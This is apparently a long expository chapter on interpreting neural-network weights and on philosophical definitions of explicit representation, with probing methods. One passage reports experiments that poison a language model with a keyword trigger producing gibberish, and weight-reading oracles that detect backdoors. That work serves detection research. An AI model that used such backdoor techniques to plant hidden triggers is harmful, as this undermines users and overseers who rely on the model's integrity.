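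Writing weights works much less well when a task has no short program. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Its three attempts averaged 50% accuracy, while a network trained in the usual way reached 97%. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gave 82%. This fits Lillicrap and Kording's suspicion that networks for recognizing objects have no short description. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for these abilities, likewise found that language models could write small control networks but lacked the precision to repair large language models without damaging them.

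### What happens when the labels move

Ahmed tested reading with fewer hints. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 no tools, only the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, written as text. The prompt identified the inputs only as red, green and blue, and the outputs only by number.

Some classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the usual class order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Through their weights, many hidden units raise the vehicle outputs and lower the animal outputs, or the reverse. Claude found this pattern and named the dataset with about 90% confidence. When Ahmed asked what each output meant, Claude got all ten right for both networks he tried.

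Ahmed then renumbered the outputs of one network so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. This did not change the network's computation or accuracy. Someone who traced the features of a truck from the pixels to the output would still have identified that output as truck. Claude correctly grouped outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 together, but it stated that the groups matched the standard order and assigned the standard names. All nine of its interpretations of pairs of related classes were wrong. For example, it mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse.

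The experiment separates a network's structure from its content. The weights show that outputs 4 and 7 have a lot in common, but Claude got the names "deer" and "horse" from its memory of a famous dataset. In another session, Claude explained, "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which." Like the wiring of pin 7 in the delivery robot, the names are facts about the world outside the code. A reader might work them out by tracing visual features through every layer, but Ahmed found no sign that Claude did so. Claude reported reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling the middle.

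The same problem arose with a network trained on satellite images. The network was 99.57% accurate, but Claude concluded that it classified photographs of animals. Claude correctly noticed that a greenish feature favoured output 4, which stood for trees, but called that output "frog".

Claude was much better at local arithmetic. Ahmed had stopped one network after only three training steps, and Claude inferred this from the network's stored running averages. Each average starts at 1 and keeps nine tenths of its old value at each step, and several were close to 0.9³, or 0.729. Nobody had told Claude the number of steps, though that number describes how the network was trained and not what it represents.

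Ahmed ran most of the tests, including the renumbering, only once. The failures also do not show that the information is missing from the weights, because following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be more than any reader could manage. A model that could write code might do better.

Goworek's team found a similar gap between structure and content in language models with 190 million parameters. The team trained one model partly on poisoned text, so that a certain keyword would make it produce gibberish, and asked Astra to tell this model from a clean one by reading the weights without running any code. Astra was right in 10 of 10 attempts when the poisoned text was present throughout training. When the poisoned text came at the end, Astra was right in only 7 of 10, which could easily be luck. It never found the keyword or described the gibberish. In the first case, it had noticed that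 some rare tokens had changed during the training of one model but not the other, and it mistook them for the keyword.

### Training a model to read weights

Any ability Astra and Claude have to read weights is a side effect of other training. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model specifically to read the weights of tiny transformers with about 2,000 parameters.

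The researchers turned each row of a weight matrix into an input token instead of writing the weights out as text. A learned layer converted the numbers in a row (eight, for example) into the 2,048 numbers that the language model uses for each token, and added a tag identifying the matrix. With these tags, the model learned in about 2,200 training steps to multiply a row by a list of activations, an operation that makes up most of a forward pass. It never learned to do this without the tags, because it could not distinguish the weights from the activations they were supposed to multiply. In source code, a declared type provides this sort of information.

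Kabra and colleagues then asked the model to calculate the result of a whole block of the target network,

h + W₂ · GELU(W₁h)

where h is the list of activations entering the block and GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Accuracy stopped at 45%. The researchers discovered that anyone could get 45.1% by looking only at h, which the block adds unchanged to its result. The language model had found this shortcut and was ignoring the weights.

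Splitting the calculation solved the problem. The language model performed one multiplication in each of five passes, and ordinary code handled the steps in between. Accuracy rose to 99% on networks the model had not seen. The model had already had access to all the weights, but it could not chain several operations together in a single pass.

Kabra and colleagues trained a second version to answer 17 kinds of diagnostic question about a network, such as whether it has "dead" units that never switch on, because predicting a network's output is not the same as interpreting it. They trained this version on roughly 4,400 networks that had various harmless faults but no backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular input.

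The researchers then tested whether the oracle's answers could reveal backdoors anyway. On one common type, it gave a backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a clean one 93% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Across four types, the figure was 81%, ranging from 74% to 89% by type. Some simple statistics of the weights did slightly better than the oracle on the type they suited, but no better than chance on others.

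The oracle flagged 20% of the clean networks at a setting that caught 94% of the backdoored networks of the common type. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, fewer than one in twenty flagged networks would have one. The researchers caution that the oracle detects statistical traces that tend to accompany backdoors, not the mechanism itself. Starting from the version that could simulate networks lowered the overall result from 81% to 73%, which suggests that the diagnosis depended little on following the computation.

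The oracle is thus better evidence that weights contain signs of unusual training than that a model can read what those weights represent. It would also be hard to scale up, because larger networks would need far more tokens. The researchers expect their method to become impractical beyond a few million parameters unless someone finds a way to compress the weights.

### Compiling programs into networks and back

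Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing networks that have a known program. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. Its programs are in RASP, a language for describing what transformers can compute. Here is the idea of a simple one, in ordinary notation:

```
is_open = (token == "[")
share_open = average(is_open over the text so far)
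```

Tracr gives `is_open` and `share_open` their own places in the network's running state and sets the weights of an attention head to calculate the average. Anyone with the program can look up where each variable is. Goworek and colleagues explain that Tracr was built to provide test cases for interpretability methods, since researchers can check a method's answer against the original program. They can't do this for trained networks, which have no original program.

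In 2024, Michaud, Liao and colleagues introduced MIPS, a system for translating trained neural networks into Python code. They trained small recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state forward, on 62 simple algorithmic tasks. MIPS looked for hidden states that corresponded to whole numbers or bits, then searched for a short formula that reproduced each update. In adding binary numbers, for example, the state mainly has to record whether to carry a 1. MIPS recovered working code for 32 of the 62 tasks.

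MIPS shows that training can sometimes produce a network that a machine can translate back into code. The networks learned their algorithms in training, whereas the algorithm in Astra's Breakout network was written into the weights. But each task could be solved by a short program, and the researchers had looked for the smallest networks that could learn it.

### Training with most weights at zero

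OpenAI researchers tried to make language models easier to read by training them to have far fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A unit with few connections cannot easily spread a feature over many others, which discourages superposition.

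The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. They froze as many parts of the network as possible at their average activation and kept only those the task needed. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

The clearest example is a circuit that closes strings. Python text can be in single or double quotes, and the closing quote has to match the opening one. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

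1. When the model reads an opening quote, an early layer sets two numbers at that position. The first is positive for either kind of quote. The second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first number to find the opening quote and copies the second number from there. Its sign determines which closing quote the model predicts.

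This answers all three questions almost as well as the source code did for `battery_level`. The second number at the position of the opening quote holds the kind of quote, and the attention head uses it. The model could still do the tasks when everything outside the circuits was frozen, and removing only the circuits severely impaired it. But this task uses 9 of the 41 connections between the string circuit's main components and the rest of the network. A reader could list the other uses of a variable in source code, but the purpose of these other connections remained to be worked out. Some of the components also respond to other things in ordinary text.

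Another circuit handles something close to a real variable. If a program contains `current = set()`, the model must use the fact that `current` is a set to continue with `.add` later. One attention head copies the name `current` to the position of `set()`. When the name appears again, a second head attends to the earlier position marked with that name and retrieves the type from there. The researchers describe this circuit as only partly interpretable, and its components have about 100 connections to the rest of the network.

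A third circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Like the RASP example, it calculates the average number of opening brackets per token so far, and if the result is high enough, the model predicts two closing brackets. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long lists because the extra tokens lower the average. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens only 0.05. The model did fail on long nested lists, and similarly capable dense models could be fooled in the same way. Correctly predicting an unnoticed mistake is stronger evidence for an interpretation than explaining known behaviour.

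The researchers call the average "nesting depth". If it stands for depth, the state misrepresents the depth of a long list. If it stands for the density of brackets, the state is correct, and the mistake comes later, when the model treats density as depth. The same ambiguity arose over whether `g0034` stood for charge or voltage, and in both cases a complete account of the mechanism doesn't settle it.

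*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* estimates that sparse models, whose weights are easier to read, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. A researcher also needed about a day for each of the three circuits, although the team had chosen tasks that looked simple. The method became hard to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the researchers do not expect it to produce a frontier model.

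### Can the remaining weights be read one by one?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) later examined how much of a sparse model is readable when nobody chooses the task in advance. They set single weights to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed a short rule for when each weight mattered, for example near words such as "called" and "shouted". To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect, with at most 25% of the effect recoverable where the rule did not apply.

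On text that wasn't used to write the rules, 15% of the non-zero weights reliably passed in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no short description that passed. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

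Individual weights are hard to read partly because a connection can exist without doing anything useful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even if researchers knew all of a model's features, superposition would create connections between unrelated ones. Some of these connections look strong but never matter because the two features do not occur together. A large weight in a dense network is therefore much weaker evidence of use than a mention of a variable in source code.

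Deleting weights after training doesn't seem to be a shortcut to simpler circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned a trained image network and found that its weights became more modular but its circuits were no smaller. Larger sparse models are possible, though they are less sparse. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million parameters, and up to 90% of their weights at zero, to predict steps in formal proofs. By contrast, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained a model with only five layers on simple children's stories and offers it as a test case for interpretability methods. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists the cost of training and the limit of tens of millions of non-zero weights as unsolved problems.

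Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse models to study existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. In the sparse model, they found a number that represented whether a string used single or double quotes, changed it to indicate single instead of double, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second experiment, they changed a number that represents whether a line of code should end in a colon, but this affected the dense model less.

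## What makes a representation explicit

In the sparse network that closes strings, the sign of one number distinguishes double quotes from single ones, and an attention head uses that sign. Under almost any definition, the network explicitly represents the kind of quote. In less clear cases, the answer depends on the definition, such as when a language model can state a fact on request but nobody can find a particular weight that holds it.

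Psychologists often use "explicit" for knowledge that a person can consciously recall or put into words. In *Mental Explicitness*, Steiner (2005) distinguishes this from whether a system represents a content explicitly. Much of what the human visual system computes never becomes conscious, but some stage of the system may still represent it explicitly.

### One number in three notations

The number eighty-four is 1010100 in binary, LXXXIV in Roman numerals and 2² × 3 × 7 as a product of primes. Each notation determines the number, so someone with enough time could answer any question about it from any of the three, but some questions take much less work to answer from one notation than from another.

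| Question | 1010100 | LXXXIV | 2² × 3 × 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it even? | Yes, the last digit is 0 | Yes, it ends in IV | Yes, there is a 2 |
| Does 7 divide it? | Do the division | Do the division | Yes, there is a 7 |
| Is it more than 63? | Yes, it has seven digits | Compare with LXIII | Multiply it out |

Representations can differ in format. *The Formats of Cognitive Representation* (Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, 2023) defines a format by the constraints on what a system can do with a vehicle in its computations. It discusses female baboons, which keep track of a ranking of families and of the individuals within each family. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp suggested that they represent this ranking in something like a tree diagram. Moving one animal to a new place in a tree changes its relations to all the others at once, whereas a baboon using a list of sentences such as "X outranks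 Y" would have to correct many entries.

A notation can therefore be explicit about one fact and not about another. The definitions explain this differently, and some hardly explain it.

### The structural view

In the classic definition, a content is explicit when a distinct physical state of the system encodes it by its form. This definition comes from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who defended the idea that thinking is computation over sentence-like symbols. A MYCIN rule, for example, encodes a claim about bacteria by the symbols it contains and their order. The claim is explicit regardless of how long anyone takes to read the rule.

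All three notations represent eighty-four explicitly in this sense. The view is less helpful for the facts in the table. The prime notation has a symbol for 7, but binary has no symbol that means "even". The final 0 in the binary numeral means there are no ones to add, so the number is even. On a strict reading, evenness is only implicit in the numeral, although anyone who knows the notation can see it at a glance.

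Pylyshyn's definition of an explicit rule, which Steiner quotes, requires only some mapping between the rule in a standard notation and the physical states of the system. Decryption is such a mapping, so this wording would include an encrypted file that nobody can read. Steiner objects that the definition doesn't specify which mappings count. Fodor also wanted the form of a state to reflect the structure of its content. Many ciphers encrypt text in blocks, and changing one letter of the message changes the whole block. No part of the block stands for any one word, so the message is not explicit in Fodor's sense until someone decrypts it.

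Fodor's motto was "No intentional causation without explicit representation". He meant that if a thought causes an action because of its content, some state in the system must represent that content explicitly. He made an exception for the rules by which the system processes its symbols. If the system had to consult an explicit rule before every step, it would need another rule for applying that one, and so on without end. So it must execute some rules without representing them, as Cummins said of the chess program and its queen.

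Steiner thinks the motto is too strong. In a neural network, background knowledge in the weights affects which pattern of activations follows which, even if no state carries that knowledge separately. He also cites evidence against the existence of neurons, or stable groups of neurons, dedicated to a single content. Defenders of the classical view can reply that they are describing thought at a more abstract level than neurons. Steiner finds this reply unconvincing in the case of explicitness, because its definition is partly about how a content is physically present.

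### Kirsh's process view

Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, warned against modelling explicitness on written words. A word on a page has a definite location and a definite meaning, keeps that meaning when someone moves it to another sentence, and is immediately available to anyone who knows the language. These properties don't always occur together. Every word of "Police police police police police" is visible, but most readers can't see at once that the sentence is about police whom other police police. Kirsh considered everyday intuitions about explicitness confused and even inconsistent. Some concern where information is, and others concern how readily someone can use it.

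Kirsh gave priority to use. He proposed that a system must be able to read an explicit symbol in constant time, meaning within a fixed limit however large the data become. Checking whether a binary number is even takes the same time for seven digits as for seven million, because only the last digit matters. Dividing it by 7 takes longer the more digits it has. In the prime notation, with the factors in increasing order, 7 can only be among the first four entries, so finding it takes constant time. By this criterion, evenness is explicit in binary, and divisibility by 7 is explicit in the prime notation but not in binary. The structural view had trouble giving these results.

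Explicitness also comes in degrees, depending on how much computation the reader has to do. "The fifth root of 3,125" is a less explicit way of writing 5, because the reader has to work it out. The phrase is more explicit for someone who has memorized the powers of five and hardly has to calculate. An encrypted file is a more extreme case. It is explicit, or nearly so, for a reader with the key, who can decrypt a block in a fixed time, at least with ciphers that treat each block separately, but it is not explicit for a reader without the key, who may find decryption practically impossible.

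Kirsh still required some structure, in that a system must be able to separate and identify its symbols easily. Andy Clark went further in *The Presence of a Symbol* (1992), arguing that a code cannot be separated from the processes that use it. He proposed measuring explicitness by how easily a system can use a piece of information and in how many ways. The robot's `battery_level` does well on both measures because it controls the choice of goal and also appears on the panel. Steiner says that Clark and Hugh Clapin would count knowledge in a network's weights as explicit if the network can easily use it, even if it has no distinct vehicle there.

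Hadley (1995), in *The "Explicit-Implicit" Distinction*, replied that Kirsh had not shown ordinary usage to be seriously confused, and argued that the constant-time criterion is far too strict because it would exclude nearly every English sentence. Longer sentences take longer to understand, and no fixed limit covers sentences of every length. A plain statement is the most familiar example of making something explicit, so a definition that excludes it is flawed. Kirsh could apply the limit only to what fits within a reader's span of attention, which he mentions as a further condition, but then someone would have to decide how wide that span is.

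In a trained network, by contrast, the criterion is too permissive. A forward pass always takes the same number of steps, so an image classifier extracts everything it can recognize from the pixels in constant time. By this criterion, the pixels would explicitly represent cats, trucks and everything else the classifier recognizes. To be informative about networks, the criterion needs a much lower limit, such as a single further layer. Baker and colleagues report that neuroscientists often use "explicit" in a similar way, for information that one further stage of plausible neural processing could access.

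*Explicitness with psychological ground* proposes a compromise that keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree. It draws support from Annette Karmiloff-Smith's studies of child development, in which knowledge becomes more explicit in several steps before it becomes conscious. The compromise suits the three notations well, because each has a distinct state that represents eighty-four and we can rank them by how much work it takes to answer a given question. If no distinct state in a network represented a fact, that fact would fail the structural requirement, however quickly the network produced the answer.

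### States with the function of indicating

In *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, Dienes and Perner (1998) base their definition of explicit representation on ordinary speech. Someone who says "The present king of France is bald" states explicitly that the king is bald and conveys only implicitly that France has a king. By analogy, a system represents a fact explicitly if it has an internal state whose function is to indicate that fact. Facts that must also hold but have no such state are implicit.

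Dienes and Perner add that the system must be able to be in at least two states, one for the fact and another for its negation or for leaving the matter open. For example, a warning light that is always on indicates nothing. The number for the kind of quote meets this condition because it can be positive or negative. The condition is harder to apply to weights because they stay fixed while a network is in use. We would have to consider what the weights could have been if training had gone differently.

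The definition also allows one part of a thought to be explicit while the rest is implicit. Dienes and Perner borrow a game from the philosopher Peter Strawson, in which a player sees an animal and calls out "cat" or "dog". The word makes only the kind of animal explicit. The rest, including which animal the player means, is implicit in the situation. A fuller representation would also pick out the individual animal, attribute being a cat to it, and mark this as true now. Dienes and Perner argue that each step requires the ones before it. A child who treats a banana as a telephone, and knows that this is pretence, has to represent "this is a telephone" without marking it as true.

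They apply this to experiments in which people see a word too briefly to notice it. People shown "butter" this way are more likely to mention butter when asked to name a milk product, but they can't say which word appeared. Dienes and Perner suggest that their minds represented the word without representing that anyone had shown it to them. A unit in an image network that responds to cats may be similarly limited. It distinguishes cats from other things, but it need not indicate which object is the cat or whether the picture is a drawing. This is a more precise version of Chalmers's worry that a list of active concepts is not a list of beliefs.

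The definition doesn't mention how much work it takes to use a state. Encrypted customer records still have the function of recording addresses, so they seem to count as explicit however slow decryption is. Steiner has a related objection about weights, which he regards as representations with the function of indicating relations in the world. If that function is enough to make them explicit, every representation is explicit, and it is unclear what an implicit one would be.

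### Contents that share a vehicle

Steiner distinguishes three ways of storing contents. In local storage, each vehicle carries one content, as the memory location `battery_level` does. In distributed storage, a pattern over several units carries a content. No unit represents anything alone, and each takes part in only one pattern at a time. In superpositional storage, the same units carry several contents at once. This definition is broader than the earlier one, which required storing more features than dimensions. The French and cooking features are stored superpositionally because they shared two units, even though there was a unit available for each.

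By Steiner's own definition, a content is explicit at a given moment if there is a distinct physical structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying it. The structure doesn't need clear boundaries in space, and its units can also help carry other contents. But if exactly the same active units carry two contents at the same time, neither is explicit, because neither has a distinct structure of its own. Most contents stored in weights are not explicit by this definition, although Steiner stresses that they still affect what the system does.

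He agrees with the classical view that an explicit content needs a distinct vehicle, but he doesn't think the vehicle needs the structure of a sentence. He has three objections to the process view. It describes how accessible information is to the system, when the question was how the information is present in it. It excludes states inside specialized parts of the mind, such as early stages of vision, whose contents other processes cannot use. It also treats a phone number someone could recall as just as explicit as one they are recalling now. Kirsh and Clark might accept that last result, since a sentence on a disk doesn't seem to become explicit only when a program loads it.

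Steiner's definition is hard to apply to the French and cooking features. If we count units, both features have the same vehicle, so neither is explicit, but if the vehicle is a direction, each feature has its own. Steiner wrote about neurons and did not consider this choice, though he allowed a vehicle to be distinct in function without being separate in space. Directions seem the better choice for networks, because the next layer can recover either feature exactly, and ignore the other, with a weighted sum of the two units. Contents that share all their units can then still be explicit.

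### Can a network have separate beliefs?

Neural networks can store many pieces of information in the same weights, which led to a well-known argument about belief. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if human memory works like certain neural networks, there are no beliefs as people ordinarily think of them. Connectionism is the study of the mind using neural networks, and folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires.

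The argument starts from what the three philosophers call propositional modularity, the idea that in everyday explanations each belief has its own content, a person can gain or lose it separately, and it can cause an action without other beliefs contributing. Suppose Maria believes that the corner shop sells milk and that her friend works there. She could go to the shop because of either belief. If she goes only for the milk, her belief about her friend does not cause the trip.

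Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output to judge 16 simple statements, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. The network's knowledge of every statement was spread over the same weights. When they trained another network on the same statements plus one more, its weights differed throughout, and no identifiable part of it stored the extra statement. They concluded that it made no sense to ask which stored statement caused a particular answer, because every answer involved all the weights. Such a network therefore contains no beliefs if beliefs have to be separate causes.

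An even smaller network shows why this is plausible. Let the input (1, 1) stand for dogs and (1, −1) for fish, and let a single output unit give 1 for animals with fur and 0 for animals without. The weights (0.5, 0.5) give 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for dogs and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for fish. Setting either weight to zero makes both answers wrong. To make the network classify fish as having fur too, someone would have to change both weights, to (1, 0), even though only one answer changes.

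Forster and Saidel replied in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology* (1994) with a concrete counterexample. They argued that two contents can share the same units and connections without both being causally active whenever one of them is. The two-weight network also allows this. If a is the stored answer for dogs and b the one for fish, the weights are always

(a/2)(1, 1) + (b/2)(1, −1)

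When the input is dogs, the part that depends on b contributes b/2 − b/2 = 0, so the answer about fish has no effect, even though it is stored in the same two weights.

The debate then moved to whether contents that act separately in this way are truly distributed. One could say that each answer in the two-weight network has its own direction in weight space, and that the answers seem shared only to someone examining the weights one at a time. The separation is unusually clean because the two inputs are perpendicular. In the network of Ramsey and colleagues, statements about the same animal shared part of their input, and a hidden layer came before the output. A similar separation might exist there, but it would be hard to find by inspecting the weights.

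Ramsey and colleagues anticipated the suggestion that beliefs are patterns of activation, which are easier to tell apart. They answered that beliefs last for years and activations only for moments. This distinction between standing and active states leaves open whether a network can represent something explicitly while it is producing an answer, which may be the more useful question for language models.

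Egan makes a more general objection in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. Quantum physics does not contain our ordinary idea of solid objects, but nobody concludes that tables and chairs don't exist. Likewise, a theory of the brain with no separate states for beliefs would not by itself show that people have no beliefs. Stich later described the original claim as one about certain sorts of connectionist models, which is narrower than a claim about neural networks in general.

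*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) contrasts a system that has a rule in its database with one that merely conforms to it, and uses the philosopher Martin Davies's notion of tacit knowledge to describe a case in between. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if a single mechanism is responsible for all the cases the rule covers. For example, one program might look up the plural of each English noun in a table, while another has a single routine for adding "s". Neither contains the statement "plurals end in s", but only the second uses the same mechanism to produce "cats", "dogs" and "robots". A neural network could tacitly know a rule in this sense without representing it explicitly.

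### Carried, usable and used

Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels at which researchers talk about representation. A state may merely carry information, it may carry useful information in a usable format, or the system may also use that information. They place explicitness, in the usual scientific sense, at the second level. For example, the retina's output carries enough information to identify the object a person is looking at, but only later stages of vision put the object's identity in a form that a simple decoder can read.

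Later stages can be more informative about objects because processing a signal can make information about its source easier to read, even though it can never add any. In the second XOR network, no single threshold on a weighted sum of the two inputs can determine whether exactly one of them is on, but a threshold on the sum of the two hidden units can. The hidden layer makes this fact easier to read, although it loses the difference between both inputs being on and both being off.

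Researchers most often test usability by asking whether a property is linearly decodable, meaning that a weighted sum and a threshold can recover it. Baker and colleagues point out that this test can be too strict, because single neurons can do more than add. It can also be too lenient, because real neurons connect to only some of the others and may not be able to form the required sum. Usable information may also be irrelevant to the task. For example, a rat's brain could represent the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable form, even though only the layout helps the rat find food. The texture would matter if the rat were trying to climb out.

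Use requires a causal connection. When someone watches a field of moving dots and judges which way most of them are going, many parts of the nervous system may carry usable information about direction, but perhaps only some affect the judgement. Researchers who study use would say that only those parts represent direction. Baker and colleagues don't think defining representation by use is always better. A person who learns a foreign phrase by its sound has stored something that may not affect how they understand the language until they learn more of it, and research on learning needs to take such states into account.

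The three levels affect what researchers are willing to claim. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they had in mind when thinking about representations and which they relied on in their publications. Some said they thought about use but published about usability, and nobody said the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that "represents" in a paper may refer to a weaker finding than the author has in mind.

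### Explicit for which reader?

Every definition of explicitness that mentions ease or use has to specify who or what uses the representation. Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of user: the whole system, a part of it such as the next layer, and someone outside it. The choice of user can change whether a representation counts as explicit. For example, each person's brain has the elaborate machinery needed to extract objects from that person's own retinal signals, so the signals might count as usable for that brain but unreadable to anyone else. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for those who have the key and the means to use it.

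An outside user can also find information in a system's state that the system itself never uses. For instance, recorded brain waves could serve as a password because everyone's are slightly different, whatever those waves do in the brain. A researcher who trains a decoder on a network's activations is an outside user. A decoder more powerful than the network's next layer may find information that is explicit for the researcher but not for the network, while a weaker one may miss information that the network easily extracts.

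A claim that some content is explicit should name the content, the state that carries it and the reader. Without these details, no one can check a claim like "the model explicitly knows Python", whereas they can check "the kind of quote is explicit at this position for that attention head". The definitions also differ in what evidence would support such a claim.

| Definition | Evidence to look for in a network | What researchers must still decide |
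|---|---|---|
| Structural | A distinct state for each content, with parts that recur in related contents | Whether vehicles are units, directions or sets of weights |
| Process | A decoder that recovers the content with little computation | Which decoder, and how much computation is too much |
| Dienes and Perner | Contrasting states with the function of indicating the fact | What gives a state its function |
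| Steiner | A state that is not the whole vehicle of another content | How to tell vehicles apart, and what their function is |
| Actual use | Changes in behaviour after an intervention on the state | Which of several contents explains the changes |

The process definition is the easiest to test once someone has chosen a decoder, because the decoder either recovers the property from new examples or doesn't. As Baker and colleagues note, such a test combines an assumption about which information is present with one about its format, so if the decoder fails, the information may still be present in another format. Testing whether a system actually uses the information requires interventions, which are much easier in a network than in a brain.

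Researchers can partly test the structural definition. They can check whether a network uses the same direction for "cat" in "the cat chased the dog" and "the dog chased the cat", and whether it separately represents which animal did the chasing. A network that represented each sentence by an unrelated pattern would lack the recurring parts that Fodor required.

Definitions that depend on function are harder to test, because philosophers disagree about where functions come from. If a state's function comes from training, researchers need to know why training favoured that state. If its function comes from what it does now, the relevant evidence comes from intervening on the state. A state that training favoured for one task might later serve another, and two researchers with the same complete measurements could then disagree about what it explicitly represents.

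## Testing whether information is easy to decode

Researchers most often test whether a network represents a property explicitly by training a small model, called a probe, to predict the property from the network's activations. If a very simple probe succeeds, they call the property explicit in those activations.

### The linear probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether the tenth layer of a language model has information about whether a sentence is in the past tense. They run the model on several thousand sentences whose tense they already know and save the layer's activations h for each one. A linear probe then computes

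p(past | h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here w contains one weight for each activation, w·h is the weighted sum, b is a single number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The probability is above one half exactly when w·h + b is above 0, so the probe's prediction depends only on whether the weighted sum is above the threshold −b.

The researchers adjust w and b by gradient descent to reduce the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct answer. The language model's own weights stay fixed. They then measure the probe's accuracy on new sentences. With more than two possible answers, the usual formula, as given by Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, is

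p(y | h) = softmax(W(h − h̄) + b)

W has a row of weights for each answer, h̄ is the average activation, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A successful probe also suggests a vehicle for the property, because its weights pick out one or more directions in activation space.

### Exclusive-or before and after the hidden layer

The small exclusive-or (XOR) network shows what a linear probe can miss. Suppose a probe on the two raw inputs could always tell whether exactly one of them is on. Its weighted sum would have to be positive in those two cases and not in the other two:

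w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0

b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two conditions on the first line gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the two on the second line gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so every linear threshold gets at least one of the four cases wrong. The threshold x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0 gets three right and fails only when both inputs are on.

A linear probe on the hidden layer gets all four cases right. The first hidden unit counts the inputs that are on, and the second is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. The expression h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5 is therefore 0.5 when exactly one input is on and −0.5 otherwise, so the probe can classify each case by its sign.

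The hidden layer has not added any information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, or how surprising its value is on average, and H(X | Y) is how surprising it still is on average to someone who knows Y. If the four input pairs are equally likely, the answer to XOR has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing either the two inputs or the two hidden units removes all of this uncertainty, so each pair carries the full bit, but in a different format.

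### When the decoder does the work

A probe with a hidden layer could get all four cases right from the raw inputs by computing XOR itself. Its success would show only that the inputs determine the answer. In general, the more powerful a decoder is, the less we learn from its success about the network it reads.

Even a linear probe can succeed by memorizing labels when the activations don't encode the property being tested. In a layer with 2,048 activations, a linear threshold can assign two labels to 2,049 points in any combination, unless the points all lie on one hyperplane. If the labels are parts of speech, a probe could memorize one label per word from activations that reveal only which word it is, because a word such as "dog" is nearly always a noun.

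John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect when a probe is memorizing. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be labeled a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe is 95% accurate on real parts of speech and 90% accurate on random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and memorizing could explain most of its success. If its accuracy on the random labels is 60%, its selectivity is 35 points.

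Wang's team used selectivity to track 12 properties, including parts of speech and types of name, through the training of two language models. They also measured how strongly the gradient of each model's loss was concentrated on the directions the probes had found. For 11 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one, this concentration first peaked before selectivity rose most steeply. For some properties, it later fell and rose again while the probes' scores stayed level or kept rising. A probe's score therefore doesn't measure how much a property matters to the model's predictions at that point in training.

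### Information relative to a reader

Mutual information takes no account of how hard information is to extract. In 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that does, which they called V-information. V is a family of decoders, such as all linear probes, and the measure is how much the best decoder in the family gains from seeing the activations:

I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h)

H_V(y | h) is the lowest average of −log₂ p(y | h) that any decoder in the family can reach, and H_V(y) is the lowest average that any decoder in the family can reach without using h. For XOR, the values are as follows.

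| Family of decoders | Raw inputs | Hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Probes with two hidden units | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| All possible decoders | 1 bit | 1 bit |

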